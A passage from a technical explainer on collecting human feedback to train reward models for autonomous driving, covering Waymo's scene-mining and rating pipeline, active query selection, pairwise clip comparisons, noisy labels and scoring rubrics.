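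Suppose a route has ten junctions and the car can behave in two ways at each, only one of them acceptable. If it chooses at random, it passes one drive in 1,024. With twenty junctions, it passes about one in a million. A single verdict on a failed drive doesn't show which junction caused the failure. If the rater judges each junction separately, one drive is enough to learn the right choice at all of them.

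Driving systems don't start by choosing at random, though. A policy that has learned from human drivers and handles each junction correctly 90% of the time would pass about 35% of drives with ten junctions, giving the developer plenty of successful and failed drives to compare. The practical importance of the exponential result therefore depends on how good the system already is.

People may judge a drive by its average quality instead of its total. Then a longer drive would not push the verdict further along the sigmoid, and the exponential factor would disappear. But each event would count for less in a longer drive. A rude merge that takes 5 points off the total lowers the average by 0.5 over ten steps, but by less than 0.01 over 600. The merge would barely affect the verdict on a long drive, so the verdict would still be uninformative.

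### What the rater's numbers mean

Sum feedback requires the rater's scores to match the underlying rewards on average. A person would need to know that a drive was worth 48 rather than 40, and to use the same scale for every drive. Ren and Xie show that pairwise comparisons of whole trajectories can replace these scores. The main error term still grows with H in the same way, apart from constants that depend on the preference model. Those constants may matter for long drives. If one policy earns 24 points more than another, the rater's choice is almost certain under the Bradley–Terry formula, and further comparisons reveal little about the size of the difference.

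Ren and Xie also find that learning from whole-trajectory scores takes more data than Du and colleagues' results might suggest. With a fixed dataset that has good coverage, Ren and Xie's method needs about H⁴/ε² trajectories to come within ε of the best total. No method can do substantially better with such scores, and they attribute one factor of H to the missing step-by-step rewards.

The difference probably comes from the noise in the scores. In Du and colleagues' model, the score for a 600-step drive has a standard deviation of about 24.5. Ren and Xie allow any score between 0 and H that is correct on average, so a rater could give half of a set of equally good drives 0 and the other half 600, which would make the standard deviation 300.

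The benefit of shorter segments depends on how a rater's errors grow with the length of what they judge. If each score is off by about 5 points, whatever the length, one verdict on the whole drive has an error of 5, while the sum of sixty segment scores has an error of about 39. If each error is instead 10% of the largest possible score for the stretch being judged, the whole-drive score is off by 6 and the sum of the sixty by only about 0.8. These figures assume that errors are independent and partly cancel, which they don't if a rater is consistently too generous.

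### The cost of more verdicts

The regret bounds depend on the number of drives and don't account for how many labels each drive needs. For a thousand drives of sixty segments each, labeling every segment takes 60,000 answers instead of 1,000, one per drive. With sum feedback, the developer would pay for sixty times as many labels and learn little more about which policy is better.

With binary feedback, there is a point beyond which further division stops helping even if labels are free. The lower bound that Liu and colleagues prove contains the exponential factor multiplied by √m:

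exp(H·r_max/2m) × √m

This product is smallest when m = H·r_max, which gives 60 segments of five seconds in the five-minute example. The product is about 64 for ten segments, 13 for sixty and 26 for six hundred. If labels are scarce rather than drives, the best number under the same formula is about thirty segments of ten seconds. Neither figure is a recommended clip length, because the value of r_max is invented here and a lower bound does not show how a particular algorithm will perform. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, regret fell substantially as the number of segments rose from 1 to 24, although this formula would be smallest at two or three.

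The theory also assumes that the rater answers the sixtieth question as carefully as the first. But Efroni and colleagues mention that users may lose patience and become more negative about an interface when a company asks them to score many of its steps. A rater who labels every five seconds of a drive could react the same way, especially as most of those segments show a car staying in its lane.

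## Choosing which seconds a rater sees

Developers usually choose which moments raters will judge, so that raters don't have to watch uneventful driving. Some search recorded driving for difficult situations, while others look for the comparisons that would improve the reward model most. Both approaches save raters a lot of time, but developers learn little about the driving that nobody watched.

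### From millions of miles to three paths

Xu and colleagues describe the first approach in their paper on Waymo's dataset. They tried the first two steps on recent logs covering 6,391,012 miles. If the cars averaged 30 miles an hour, one person would need about 213,000 hours to watch them all, or more than a century of full-time work.

| Step | Input | Output | Who or what decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
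| Mining | 6,391,012 miles | 6,888 miles | Rules and AI models |
| Filtering | 6,888 miles | About 2,070 miles | People |
| Finding the critical moment | A 20-second scene | One frame | A rater |
| Proposing paths | One frame | Up to 64 paths | A prediction model |
| Sampling paths | Up to 64 paths | Usually fewer than 12 | Software |
| Choosing paths | Usually fewer than 12 | Three | A rater |

Mining uses labels that software has already attached to the recordings, such as the positions and predicted movements of nearby road users. The software applies rules to these labels to find situations such as a cyclist losing control or an oncoming car cutting across the vehicle's path. Google's Gemini, a vision-language model (VLM) that takes images and text and answers in text, also searches for unusual objects. This leaves 6,888 miles of driving, which would take about 230 hours to watch at 30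 miles an hour. People then keep about 30% of what the software found, or 0.03% of the original distance.

This moves the decision about what is worth watching from the rater to the software. The people who filter the results can remove dull clips but can't recover good ones that the rules discarded. If the labelling software misses a child between two parked cars, a rule about pedestrians won't find that scene. The rules also describe difficult scenes rather than poor driving, so a car that brakes jerkily on an empty road matches none of the criteria, even though passengers would notice the braking.

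To check that their clips were unusual, Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score scenes from several datasets for rarity, from 0 to 100. Their dataset scored well above the others, and its rarest tenth averaged about 93. But these scores don't measure how many rare scenes the mining missed, and Gemini had also helped find some of the clips.

Other developers search for poor driving directly. Sun and colleagues selected human driving that scored badly on a rule-based metric. Takeovers, when a human driver takes control from the automated system, can also be worth reviewing. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an automated judge called the Critic, which flags poor driving in the company's logs. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic examines millions of road miles a week so engineers can focus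 on the most complex cases. Neither post reports how much poor driving the Critic misses.

Once a scene passes the filter, a rater watches all 20 seconds to understand the event and work out what the car should do. The rater then finds the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the event is visible to the cameras, and records why they chose it. The written reasons help keep raters consistent, and the developer can use them for training and analysis. A person still makes the judgement, and later raters don't have to work out which decision they are judging.

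Xu and colleagues also tell raters to choose a frame in which the car has already started to react, to avoid a bias from its earlier motion. That instruction can conflict with choosing the first frame in which the hazard is visible. Suppose a hazard is visible for 1.5 seconds before the car brakes. At 30 miles an hour, the car travels about 20 metres in that time. If the rater picks the frame where braking starts, none of the proposed paths can show what an earlier reaction would have achieved.

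A prediction model generates up to 64 paths from the chosen frame, using the detected objects, the map and the predicted movements of other road users. Software groups the paths by speed, acceleration and lane changes, then samples from each group, typically taking the leftmost, middle and rightmost. The rater picks three of the remaining paths. At least one must be good or acceptable driving, and the other two should show different behaviour that may be worse.

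Comparing all 64 paths in pairs would take 2,016 comparisons, while comparing three paths takes only three. But the rater can consider only the paths the model proposes. If the best response was to slow slightly and let a bus in, but the model proposed only hard braking and lane changes, the rater can't choose it. Because the rater selects the three paths for contrast, the paths' scores also don't show how often the model plans badly.

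### Asking about clips that reward models disagree on

Mining rules require someone to describe in advance what makes a scene worth watching. Active learning instead chooses questions based on what the reward model has yet to learn. Christiano and colleagues did this with an ensemble of three reward models, each trained on a different random resample of the raters' answers, so that the models' predictions could differ where the answers were inconclusive.

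For each pair of clips that a person would see, the system drew about ten candidate pairs. Each reward model predicted the probability that a rater would prefer the first clip, and the system kept the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance. Suppose the three predictions for a pair are 10%, 50% and 90%. Their variance is about 0.107, which makes the pair a good one to show a rater. If all three models predict 50%, the average is the same but the variance is 0. The models then agree that the clips are about equally good, and a rater's answer would probably do little to improve them.

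The researchers compared this method with choosing pairs at random, using answers calculated from each task's true reward instead of answers from people. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement made performance worse, possibly because models trained on overlapping answers make some of the same wrong predictions, and the method then passes over pairs where a person would have corrected them. The method may also favour odd clips that are unlike the policy's usual behaviour. The researchers call it a crude approximation and say a better method would estimate the value of the information in each answer.

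When the clips were recorded also matters. In another experiment, the researchers collected answers only at the beginning of training, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. Driving clips could go out of date in the same way, because a new version of the system may make mistakes that never appeared in the old recordings.

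### Generating the questions

In a simulator, a developer can generate useful pairs of clips instead of waiting for them to turn up. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, generated pairs of driving trajectories that were physically possible for the car and asked people to choose between them. In simulated driving, their method found the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate new trajectories.

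As in Liu and colleagues' analysis, the reward is usually a weighted sum of features, here ones such as heading, position in the lane and distance from another car. The system starts with many possible sets of weights, w, and updates their probabilities after each answer:

P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × P(w)

The Bradley–Terry formula gives P(answer | w), so weights that predicted the answer become more likely. Sadigh and colleagues chose the question expected to rule out as much of the space of possible weights as they could, a rule known as volume removal. Let p be the probability that the rater picks the first clip under one set of weights, and let p̄ be its average over all the possible sets. For two clips:

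volume removal = 1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)²

This is highest when p̄ is ½. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, point out that two identical clips always meet that condition, although the answer would be useless. They propose information gain instead:

information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p)

H measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a certain outcome to 1 for an even chance. The first term is high when the system can't predict the answer. The second term is high when the rater would struggle to choose, which would leave the answer uncertain even if the system knew the right weights. The best questions therefore have answers that are hard for the system to predict but easy for the rater to give.

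Suppose the system assigns equal probability to two sets of weights, one for a rater who cares mostly about caution and one for a rater who cares mostly about progress. The table compares the two rules with the variance that Christiano and colleagues use.

| First clip and second clip | Cautious rater picks first | Progress-minded rater picks first | Volume removal | Information gain | Variance |
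| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two identical clips | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits | 0 |
| Slow, wide pass and quick, close pass | 90% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.53 bits | 0.16 |
| Waiting behind a truck and passing it | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| Safe pass and crash | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 bits | 0 |

Volume removal gives the first three questions the same value. Variance ranks all four questions in the same order as information gain, so the ensemble method at least avoids showing a rater identical clips.

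Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules in a driving simulation, where 15 people each answered 15 questions from each rule. The participants found the information-gain questions easier, and volume removal more often produced clips they could not tell apart. The participants also preferred the driving the system learned through information gain. But in separate tests with simulated raters, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions.

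The same paper adds a rule for when to stop asking questions. Each question has a cost, measured in bits, and the system stops when every question's cost exceeds the information it would provide. The developer still has to decide how many bits a rater's time is worth.

Questions chosen for their information gain can be absurd. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, where the rater had to choose between a car that repeatedly crashed into another vehicle and a car that left the road and drove backward. To get more realistic questions, they looked for two sets of weights that were both plausible but far apart, then generated the best trajectory for each.

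Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 of these questions. The researchers then added a feature learned by a neural network to their four hand-written ones, which improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers by 2% to 21%. The study doesn't show that realistic questions work better, since the participants answered only realistic ones. The system chose its questions using only the four original features. If none of those features describes courtesy, the system can't target questions at it, much as a mining rule can't find a situation its author never thought of.

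### Newer ways to choose questions

Tracking the probability of every possible reward is manageable with four weights but not with a large neural network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tracks uncertainty along only a few directions in the network's parameter space. The method trains the network on a small set of answers, records how its parameters change, and finds the few directions that capture most of this change. It then uses the uncertainty along those directions to choose questions from an existing pool, one at a time, until it reaches a fixed number. Choosing from a pool suits recorded driving well. However, because the first answers determine the directions, the method may overlook qualities that those answers did not involve.

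A system can also select when to query a rater. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), a system driving on a simulated highway could query an expert for a preference, and developers could adjust a threshold to balance the number of queries against performance. The expert was a trained neural network rather than a person. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) applies information gain to the choice between routes on a street map, which concerns the whole trip rather than a few seconds.

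In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a vision-language model (VLM) chooses which driving policy people will judge. It compares every pair of newly trained policies in the racing game, using their trajectories and video, and people evaluate only the highest-ranked one. With ten policies, the VLM makes 45 comparisons, and people never see the other nine policies, even if they would have preferred one of them.

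*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) assumes that a passenger prefers whichever of two trips had the higher average emotion score, so nobody has to be asked to remember and compare them. The researchers tested this only with simulated passengers, and an average over the trip doesn't show which moment pleased or upset someone.

### Estimating how often faults happen

A developer who watches only selected clips can't tell from them how often the whole fleet drives badly. Suppose raters find a fault in 20% of the clips that pass a 0.03% screen. Those faulty clips make up 0.006% of all driving. If f is the share of discarded clips that also contain a fault, then:

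share of all clips with a fault = 0.0003 × 0.20 + 0.9997 × f

The first part gives a minimum of 0.006%, but f is unknown. If one discarded clip in a thousand has a fault, the total is about 0.106%, and nobody watched about 94% of the faulty clips. The 20% can also change even if the driving doesn't, because stricter mining rules would send raters a different mix of clips.

The developer can estimate f by showing raters a random sample of the discarded clips. If they watch 3,000 clips of 20 seconds, which takes about 17 hours, and find no faults, the developer can be 95% confident that f is below about 0.1%. At a limit of 0.006%, the discarded clips would add at most about as many faults as raters have already found. To reach that limit, raters would have to watch about 50,000 clips without finding a fault. That would take about 278 hours, longer than watching everything the mining step kept,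 assuming the cars drove at 30 miles an hour. These figures assume that the clips are independent and that raters notice every fault. If they notice only 80% of faults, the limits rise by a quarter.

The developer can use those hours better by sampling some discarded clips more heavily than others. Good candidates are the roughly 4,800 miles that people rejected after mining and scenes that only just failed a mining rule. Each fault must then be weighted by the inverse of its clip's chance of selection, so a fault counts as ten faulty clips if that chance was one in ten, and as 10,000 if it was one in 10,000. A single fault in an ordinary-looking clip can therefore change the estimate a lot, but it also shows the developer what kind of scene the mining rules miss.

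Selection also distorts tests of a reward model. Its accuracy will probably look worse on pairs that an ensemble disagreed about than it would on ordinary driving. Katz and colleagues avoided this by testing on 75 separate pairs generated from random weights, although these don't represent everyday traffic either.

Selected clips cause less trouble in training, because a rater's opinion of a clip need not depend on how common the situation is. But a reward model trained only on emergencies has to extrapolate to how people would judge ordinary driving, where a policy trained against it will spend most of its time. Labels on randomly chosen clips would give the reward model some examples of ordinary driving too.

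## Comparing two short clips

After a developer chooses which moments to show, the simplest question to ask a rater is which of two clips is better. Christiano and colleagues built a training method around that question in 2017, and later studies adapted the method to driving.

### The training loop

The method repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts in a simulator or game, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
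2. Software cuts pairs of clips from the recordings, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a rater.
3. The rater picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
4. The system refits the reward model to the answers, and the policy trains on the new predictions.

These steps run at the same time, so the policy keeps training while the raters work. The first clips come from a policy that acts at random. In the simulated robot tasks, comparisons of these clips made up a quarter of the total. The researchers then asked for comparisons gradually less often, halving the rate by the two-millionth frame. The early comparisons gave the reward model a reasonable start, and the slowing rate left some for situations the policy only reached later.

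The raters were contractors who had read one or two sentences about each task. Their instructions were to choose the clip in which "better things happen", consider only what they could see, and ignore how the player got into its situation. For Atari games, they first had to play for five minutes, because it is often hard to tell from a short clip what a game is about.

With 700 answers, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 answers and had more mixed results. The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

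The task closest to driving was Enduro, an Atari racing game that rewards overtaking. The researchers wanted the car to stay level with the traffic instead, so they judged about 1,300 pairs of clips themselves, favouring those in which it did. At the contractors' usual three to five seconds per pair, that would take 65 to 108 minutes. The policy learned to stay almost exactly level with moving cars for much of the game, but it made mistakes when the background changed.

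The researchers also tested Enduro with its usual goal, and training on contractors' answers produced a better player than the same kind of training on the game's own score. A car that acts at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it learns little from the score. The contractors also favoured clips in which the car was catching up, so their answers gave it more to learn from.

### How long a clip should be

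Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. When they replaced the clips with single frames in the robot tasks, the results were much worse, and they would have needed many more comparisons to match the original results. The answers in this test were calculated from the true reward instead of given by people, so it measured how much the reward model learned, not how well people judged.

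Raters needed a while to understand even a very short clip, but for longer clips judging time grew roughly linearly with length. The researchers therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time was linear. These lasted 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks and 1.7 seconds in the Atari games.

The table uses invented numbers to show why this rule makes sense. The rater takes two seconds to understand each second of footage, with a minimum of three seconds per clip. The information from a comparison grows with the square root of clip length, so clips four times as long give twice as much information.

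| Clip length | Judging time | Comparisons per hour | Information per comparison | Information per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 seconds | 3 seconds | 1,200 | 0.71 | 850 |
| 1.5 seconds | 3 seconds | 1,200 | 1.22 | 1,470 |
| 3 seconds | 6 seconds | 600 | 1.73 | 1,040 |
| 6 seconds | 12 seconds | 300 | 2.45 | 735 |

Lengthening the clips from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds doesn't make them take longer to compare. Beyond 1.5 seconds, doubling the length halves the number of comparisons a person can make in the same time, and the extra information in each comparison doesn't make up for the loss.

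The best clip length depends on how hard the scene is to understand. If a rater needed six seconds to take in a busy junction, the best clip in this example would last three seconds. A clip also has to be long enough to show the manoeuvre. The lane-change and traffic studies described below used clips of five to ten seconds but did not report judging times, so it isn't clear how close they came to the best length.

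Each comparison took less than a tenth as long as in earlier work by Riad Akrour and others, who asked people to compare whole trajectories. But Akrour's tasks were much simpler and used hand-written features. A reward with only a few unknown weights can be learned from fewer answers, so comparing whole trajectories is more practical.

Short clips can also leave out too much. In the game Q\*bert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

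### Why compare clips instead of scoring them?

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found it much easier for people to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. They give no measurements of this difference, but it is plausible, because a rater who becomes stricter during the afternoon will give lower scores to equally good clips. When the rater compares two clips, the same strictness applies to both, so it has little effect on which one they prefer.

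The researchers tested whether the reward model learned more easily from comparisons than from total rewards. They trained one version on the exact totals and another on comparisons calculated from them. Although the totals contained no human error, comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, probably because the totals varied so much in size. In the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither version was consistently better.

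A developer can also turn scores into comparisons. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this with other researchers' ratings of simulated robots. One person's 159 ratings produced 9,195 pairs, excluding ties. These pairs provide much less information than 9,195 separate answers would, because a single careless rating could affect up to 158 of them.

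### Teaching a driving style

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Lane Changing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the loop to lane changes in a traffic simulator. The researchers first trained a policy on a hand-written reward for speed, with penalties for collisions and lane changes. They then showed random pairs of clips to people who preferred either cautious or aggressive driving. The clips lasted five seconds when a stationary vehicle blocked the lane and eight seconds in moving traffic. The researchers collected 6,000 sets of clips but did not report how many people labelled them.

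Fine-tuning changed the policies' driving as expected over 1,000 simulated runs each. The aggressive policy made 49.1% more lane changes than the original within 40 metres of the stationary vehicle, and 27.4% more within 40 metres of the vehicle ahead in moving traffic. The cautious policy made 6.7% and 35.5% more lane changes beyond 40 metres in the same two situations.

The researchers chose 40 metres because it separated the raters' answers. Aggressive raters preferred changes below that distance in more than 85% of cases, and cautious raters preferred changes above it in more than 90%. A one-line rule based on this distance would reproduce most of the labels, so this is a weak test of whether feedback can capture something that engineers can't write down. The rule also ignores speed. In moving traffic, the automated car drove at 80 to 120 km/h and other vehicles at up to 72 km/h. Behind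 a vehicle doing 72 km/h, the automated car would close a 40-metre gap in 3 seconds at 120 km/h but in 18 seconds at 80 km/h.

Researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto found it inefficient to label driving styles by hand. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes their alternative, TrajHF, which starts from takeovers. The researchers sorted these into six categories, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used the categories to find similar situations in recorded driving. Software marked the frames where the driver began an important change in speed or direction, and people checked a random sample. This produced 4,489 clips of aggressive driving.

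TrajHF then rewards a planned four-second path for staying close to the recorded driver's path, so it learns from examples selected for their style rather than from pairwise choices. The researchers used comparisons only to test the result, because distance from the recorded path didn't reliably show whether a plan would overtake a cyclist or stay behind.

Five professional annotators compared the paths without knowing which model had produced them. The test used 199 clips chosen because the original model's driving was far from the desired style. The fine-tuned model did at least as well as the original in 75.2% of comparisons, against 65.3% for a version trained by imitation alone. These figures include ties, so without the share of ties they don't show how often the annotators preferred the fine-tuned model. If half the comparisons were ties, for example, 75.2% would mean that it won 25.2%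 of the time and lost 24.8%.

Muslimani and colleagues trained aggressive and timid policies in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. An unreported number of experts watched videos of 79 three-lap races and ranked them in small groups from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 pairs. The researchers' fastest policies averaged about four and a half minutes per lap, so a race would last roughly 14 minutes, far longer than the clips in the other studies. The 118 pairs were probably enough because the researchers used them to set only two weights in the reward, one for overtaking and one for collisions.

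When the researchers tested the two styles with 552 cars, the aggressive policies attempted more overtakes, finished higher, collided more often and left the track more often than the timid ones. Compared with policies trained on the default reward, the aggressive ones collided more often but did not attempt significantly more overtakes or finish significantly higher.

A third reward, for fast driving, used synthetic labels. Software compared the lap times of 56 recorded runs and produced 1,429 pairs, so that experiment tested the training method rather than human judgement.

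### Several clips from the same starting point

Christiano and colleagues usually compared clips that began in different situations. Doing the same with driving would bring back the problem of unequal traffic. If the clips are short, a simulator can largely avoid this problem by starting both from the same moment.

Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, applied this kind of comparison to the simulated traffic that developers use to test driving systems. For their method, TrafficRLHF, they generated five ten-second simulations from each of 500 recorded scenes. People picked the most realistic of the five, and the researchers treated it as better than each of the other four. Each choice therefore gave four pairs, for a total of 2,000. The paper says that anyone with driving experience can do the labelling but doesn't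 report how many people took part.

Ranking all five versions of a scene would give ten pairs, but the rater would have to put even the worst versions in order. Picking only the best is quicker and gives four pairs, though one mistake can affect several of them. One pair is wrong if the rater picks the second-best version, and all four are wrong if they pick the worst.

Raters could also answer that none of the versions looked realistic, in which case the researchers used the recorded traffic as the winner. This gave the reward model an example of acceptable behaviour, which comparisons among generated versions alone couldn't provide.

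After fine-tuning, the average share of simulated vehicles that crashed or left the road fell from 27.1% to 5.4%. With the same reward model, the share also fell in two other traffic generators, from 31.4% to 23% and from 39% to 22%. But software can count crashes without human help, so these results don't show that people found the traffic more realistic. A statistical comparison with real driving improved in three of five test settings, barely changed in one and got worse when the vehicles had to reach set waypoints. The reported human preference score came from the reward model, and training had optimised the traffic to score well on that model, so a new set of human comparisons would have been better evidence.

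Starting every pair from the same moment also limits what the reward model can learn. Adding 10 points to the score of every clip from one scene changes none of the predicted choices within that scene, so the answers can't show whether following a truck at a safe distance is better than being stuck beside it. To learn that, the model needs some pairs with different starting points, or clips long enough to include the decision that led to each situation.

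Each situation in a road recording happened only once, so a developer who wants to compare two ways of handling it has to simulate the alternative or ask raters to judge a planned path open-loop, meaning without the car driving it.

### Ties and wrong answers

Raters who can't tell which of two clips is better should be able to call a tie or skip the pair, because a forced choice would be close to random. A tie moves the clips' predicted total rewards closer together, while a skipped pair has no effect on training. Christiano and colleagues note that ties provide useful information as long as they aren't too common.

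Wrong answers are harder to deal with because they look like any other answer. Suppose the reward model gives the first clip 5 points more than the second, but the rater chooses the second. The usual cross-entropy loss is then large, so training adjusts the model strongly to close the gap. Christiano and colleagues weakened this adjustment by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability of either choice above 5%.

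Muslimani and colleagues went further with a loss called Soft-TAC. With R for a clip's total reward (discounted slightly over time):

Soft-TAC loss = 1 − average of tanh(R of chosen clip − R of rejected clip)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends, so an answer has almost no further effect once the model strongly predicts the opposite. The table shows what each loss does in the example, and the last column shows how strongly it pushes on the predicted gap.

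| Loss | Value | Push on the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 5.01 | 0.99 |
| Cross-entropy with 10% random answers | 2.88 | 0.11 |
| Soft-TAC | 2.00 | 0.0002 |

In the fast-driving experiment, the reward model could not fit some of the pairs. Under cross-entropy, the large effects of these pairs on the reward weights cancelled out those of the other pairs, so the weight on making progress stopped at 0.5, compared with 7.0 under Soft-TAC. Average lap times were 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC, 276.0 with the default reward and 277.7 with cross-entropy. On three simpler tasks, there was no statistically significant difference between the two losses in the main performance measures.

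The cross-entropy formula in that comparison didn't account for random answers. Accounting for them would probably have reduced the problem, so the experiment doesn't show that Soft-TAC beats the full method from 2017.

Ignoring answers that strongly contradict the reward model can also mean losing valid ones. Suppose a rater prefers a slow clip because a child is standing near the road, but the model has learned to favour speed and has no information about the child. Soft-TAC would largely ignore that answer, just as it would an accidental click.

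### Helping raters notice and explain differences

Some wrong answers are avoidable. FARPLS, the labelling tool that Lyu and colleagues built for robot-arm videos, highlights unusual values and lets raters replay the frames behind them. It orders the pairs by the rater's experience, how difficult each pair is and how much disagreement there is about it. As raters work, it monitors their consistency and shows their progress.

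In a trial, people using FARPLS found it easier to settle on criteria and noticed more relevant details than those using an ordinary interface. They were also less bored, and their mental workload was not significantly higher. However, the tool might influence what raters care about. If a driving version highlighted hard braking and small gaps but did not measure courtesy, raters might agree more often simply because they all saw the same numbers.

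Such a tool could still show information that a video leaves out. In interviews before the trial, participants said they would consider the robot's power use and contact force if they could see them. Someone watching a driving clip can't feel how hard the car brakes, but a display could show it.

A rater's reasons can also give the developer information that the choice alone does not. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an off-road navigation simulator, using 350 comparisons in which both attempts had the same start, goal and obstacles. Raters chose between the attempts and selected reasons for their choice, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoother movement. The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. The paper doesn't report the clip length or how many raters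 took part.

Some versions of the model also included regularisation, a small penalty for rewards that were very large or changed abruptly. Three annotators then compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which. The table gives the average share of comparisons in which they preferred each policy, for two weights on the human reward.

| Reward model trained on | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 |
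| --- | --- | --- |
| Choices | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices with regularisation | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons with regularisation | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Reasons made a large difference when the model had no regularisation, but regularisation alone did at least as well and required no extra work from raters. Reasons may still help a developer understand the answers. For example, if a rater prefers a jerky clip to a smooth one with a near miss and selects "safe clearance", the developer knows that the rater noticed the near miss and cared about it.

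### When the preferred driving is unsafe

A reward model can learn a preference correctly and still produce dangerous driving. When Muslimani and colleagues trained reward models on the aggressive rankings, the penalty for collisions fell almost to zero with both loss functions. The experts had ranked the races by how aggressive they were rather than by how a car should drive, so their rankings gave the model no reason to keep the penalty. The same procedure could train a car for public roads without teaching it to avoid hitting others.

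Missing answers can cause a similar problem. The raters in the lane-change study tended not to label clips with abnormal lane changes or possible collisions. The reward model was therefore trained on little data about the most dangerous behaviour, yet it replaced the original reward and its collision penalty. Wang and colleagues limited the risk by using a separate car-following model that prevented collisions with vehicles ahead in the same lane, and by changing only the last layers of the policy network. They report the distances at which the new policies changed lanes, but not how often those policies crashed.

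One remedy is to keep some of the original training. Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues added the learned reward to the traffic generator's existing objective, while Nayak and colleagues added it to a hand-written reward with penalties for collisions. Li and colleagues included a term that kept the new policy close to the old one. These methods discourage dangerous driving but don't rule it out. Suppose a collision subtracts 100 points and a quick pass adds 12. If the pass has a 10% chance of causing a collision, the expected penalty is 10 points, so taking the risk still increases the policy's expected reward.

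A stricter form of safety-aware preference learning applies fixed safety rules first. The system discards every planned path that breaks a rule, then uses the learned preferences to choose among the rest, so even a strong preference for speed among raters can't restore a discarded path.

Removing rule-breaking paths before raters see them works best for rules with few exceptions, such as a minimum distance from pedestrians. A rule against ever crossing a double yellow line would discard a sensible path around a stopped truck. A path can also pass every check and still lead to a collision, because the system may wrongly predict how other road users will move.

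## Scoring a single short clip

Comparisons don't show whether either clip is good enough, so in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) ask people to rate each clip on its own. If someone gives 9 out of 10 to a clip where the car hesitates at a junction and 4 to a clip where it pulls out in front of a cyclist, the scores show that the hesitation was a small fault and that pulling out was unacceptable.

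But one rater's 7 may be another's 5, which is partly why Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons. Waymo tries to keep scores consistent by telling raters how many points to deduct for each kind of fault.

### Waymo's rubric

In Xu and colleagues' study, trained raters scored the three paths chosen for each scene, each covering five seconds. A viewing tool shows the whole 20-second scene, including camera images, a map and the other road users, with the paths drawn in. Raters can step through time to see how close each path would come to other people and vehicles. The other road users move as they did in the recording and don't react to the path, so the raters' judgements are open-loop.

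Every path starts with 10 points, and raters deduct points for five kinds of fault.

| Kind of fault | Examples | Deduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Collision or near miss | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking a traffic law, including those about emergency vehicles | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
| Braking | Braking needlessly, suddenly or too cautiously | 1 |
| Efficiency | Hesitating, changing lanes for no reason, overreacting to distant road users | 1 |

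A path that reacts late to one hazard and brakes needlessly for another scores 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. Raters can choose to deduct more when a path has several faults.

The rubric sets how much a near miss counts relative to jerky driving, which a rater of a long drive has to decide alone. A near miss loses as many points as needless braking and hesitation together. This fixed weighting makes scores easier to compare, but it gives odd results for dangerous driving. Taken literally, the rubric gives an 8 to a path that causes a collision and has no other fault. Raters probably don't give a crash an 8, and most crashes also involve a late reaction, but the rubric allows extra deductions only when there are several faults. Even a path with all five faults scores 2 before any extra deduction, so the lowest scores depend entirely on the rater's discretion.

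Xu and colleagues count a path as "safe and feasible" if it scores at least 6, and the best path in every scene did. But under the fixed deductions, a path with one safety fault and one legal fault also scores 6, so it would count as safe and feasible too.

The rubric also has no deduction for discourtesy. A car that speeds up to stop a bus from merging could keep all 10 points if it broke no law and caused no near miss.

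### From three ratings to a score for any plan

A driving system's plan will almost never exactly match one of the three paths that people rated. The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) therefore gives the plan the rating of a nearby rated path, and lowers the score the farther the plan is from that path.

The score checks the plan's position at 3 seconds and again at 5 seconds. Around each rated path's position at those times is a rectangle called the trust region, which extends this far from the path:

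| Time | To each side | Ahead and behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

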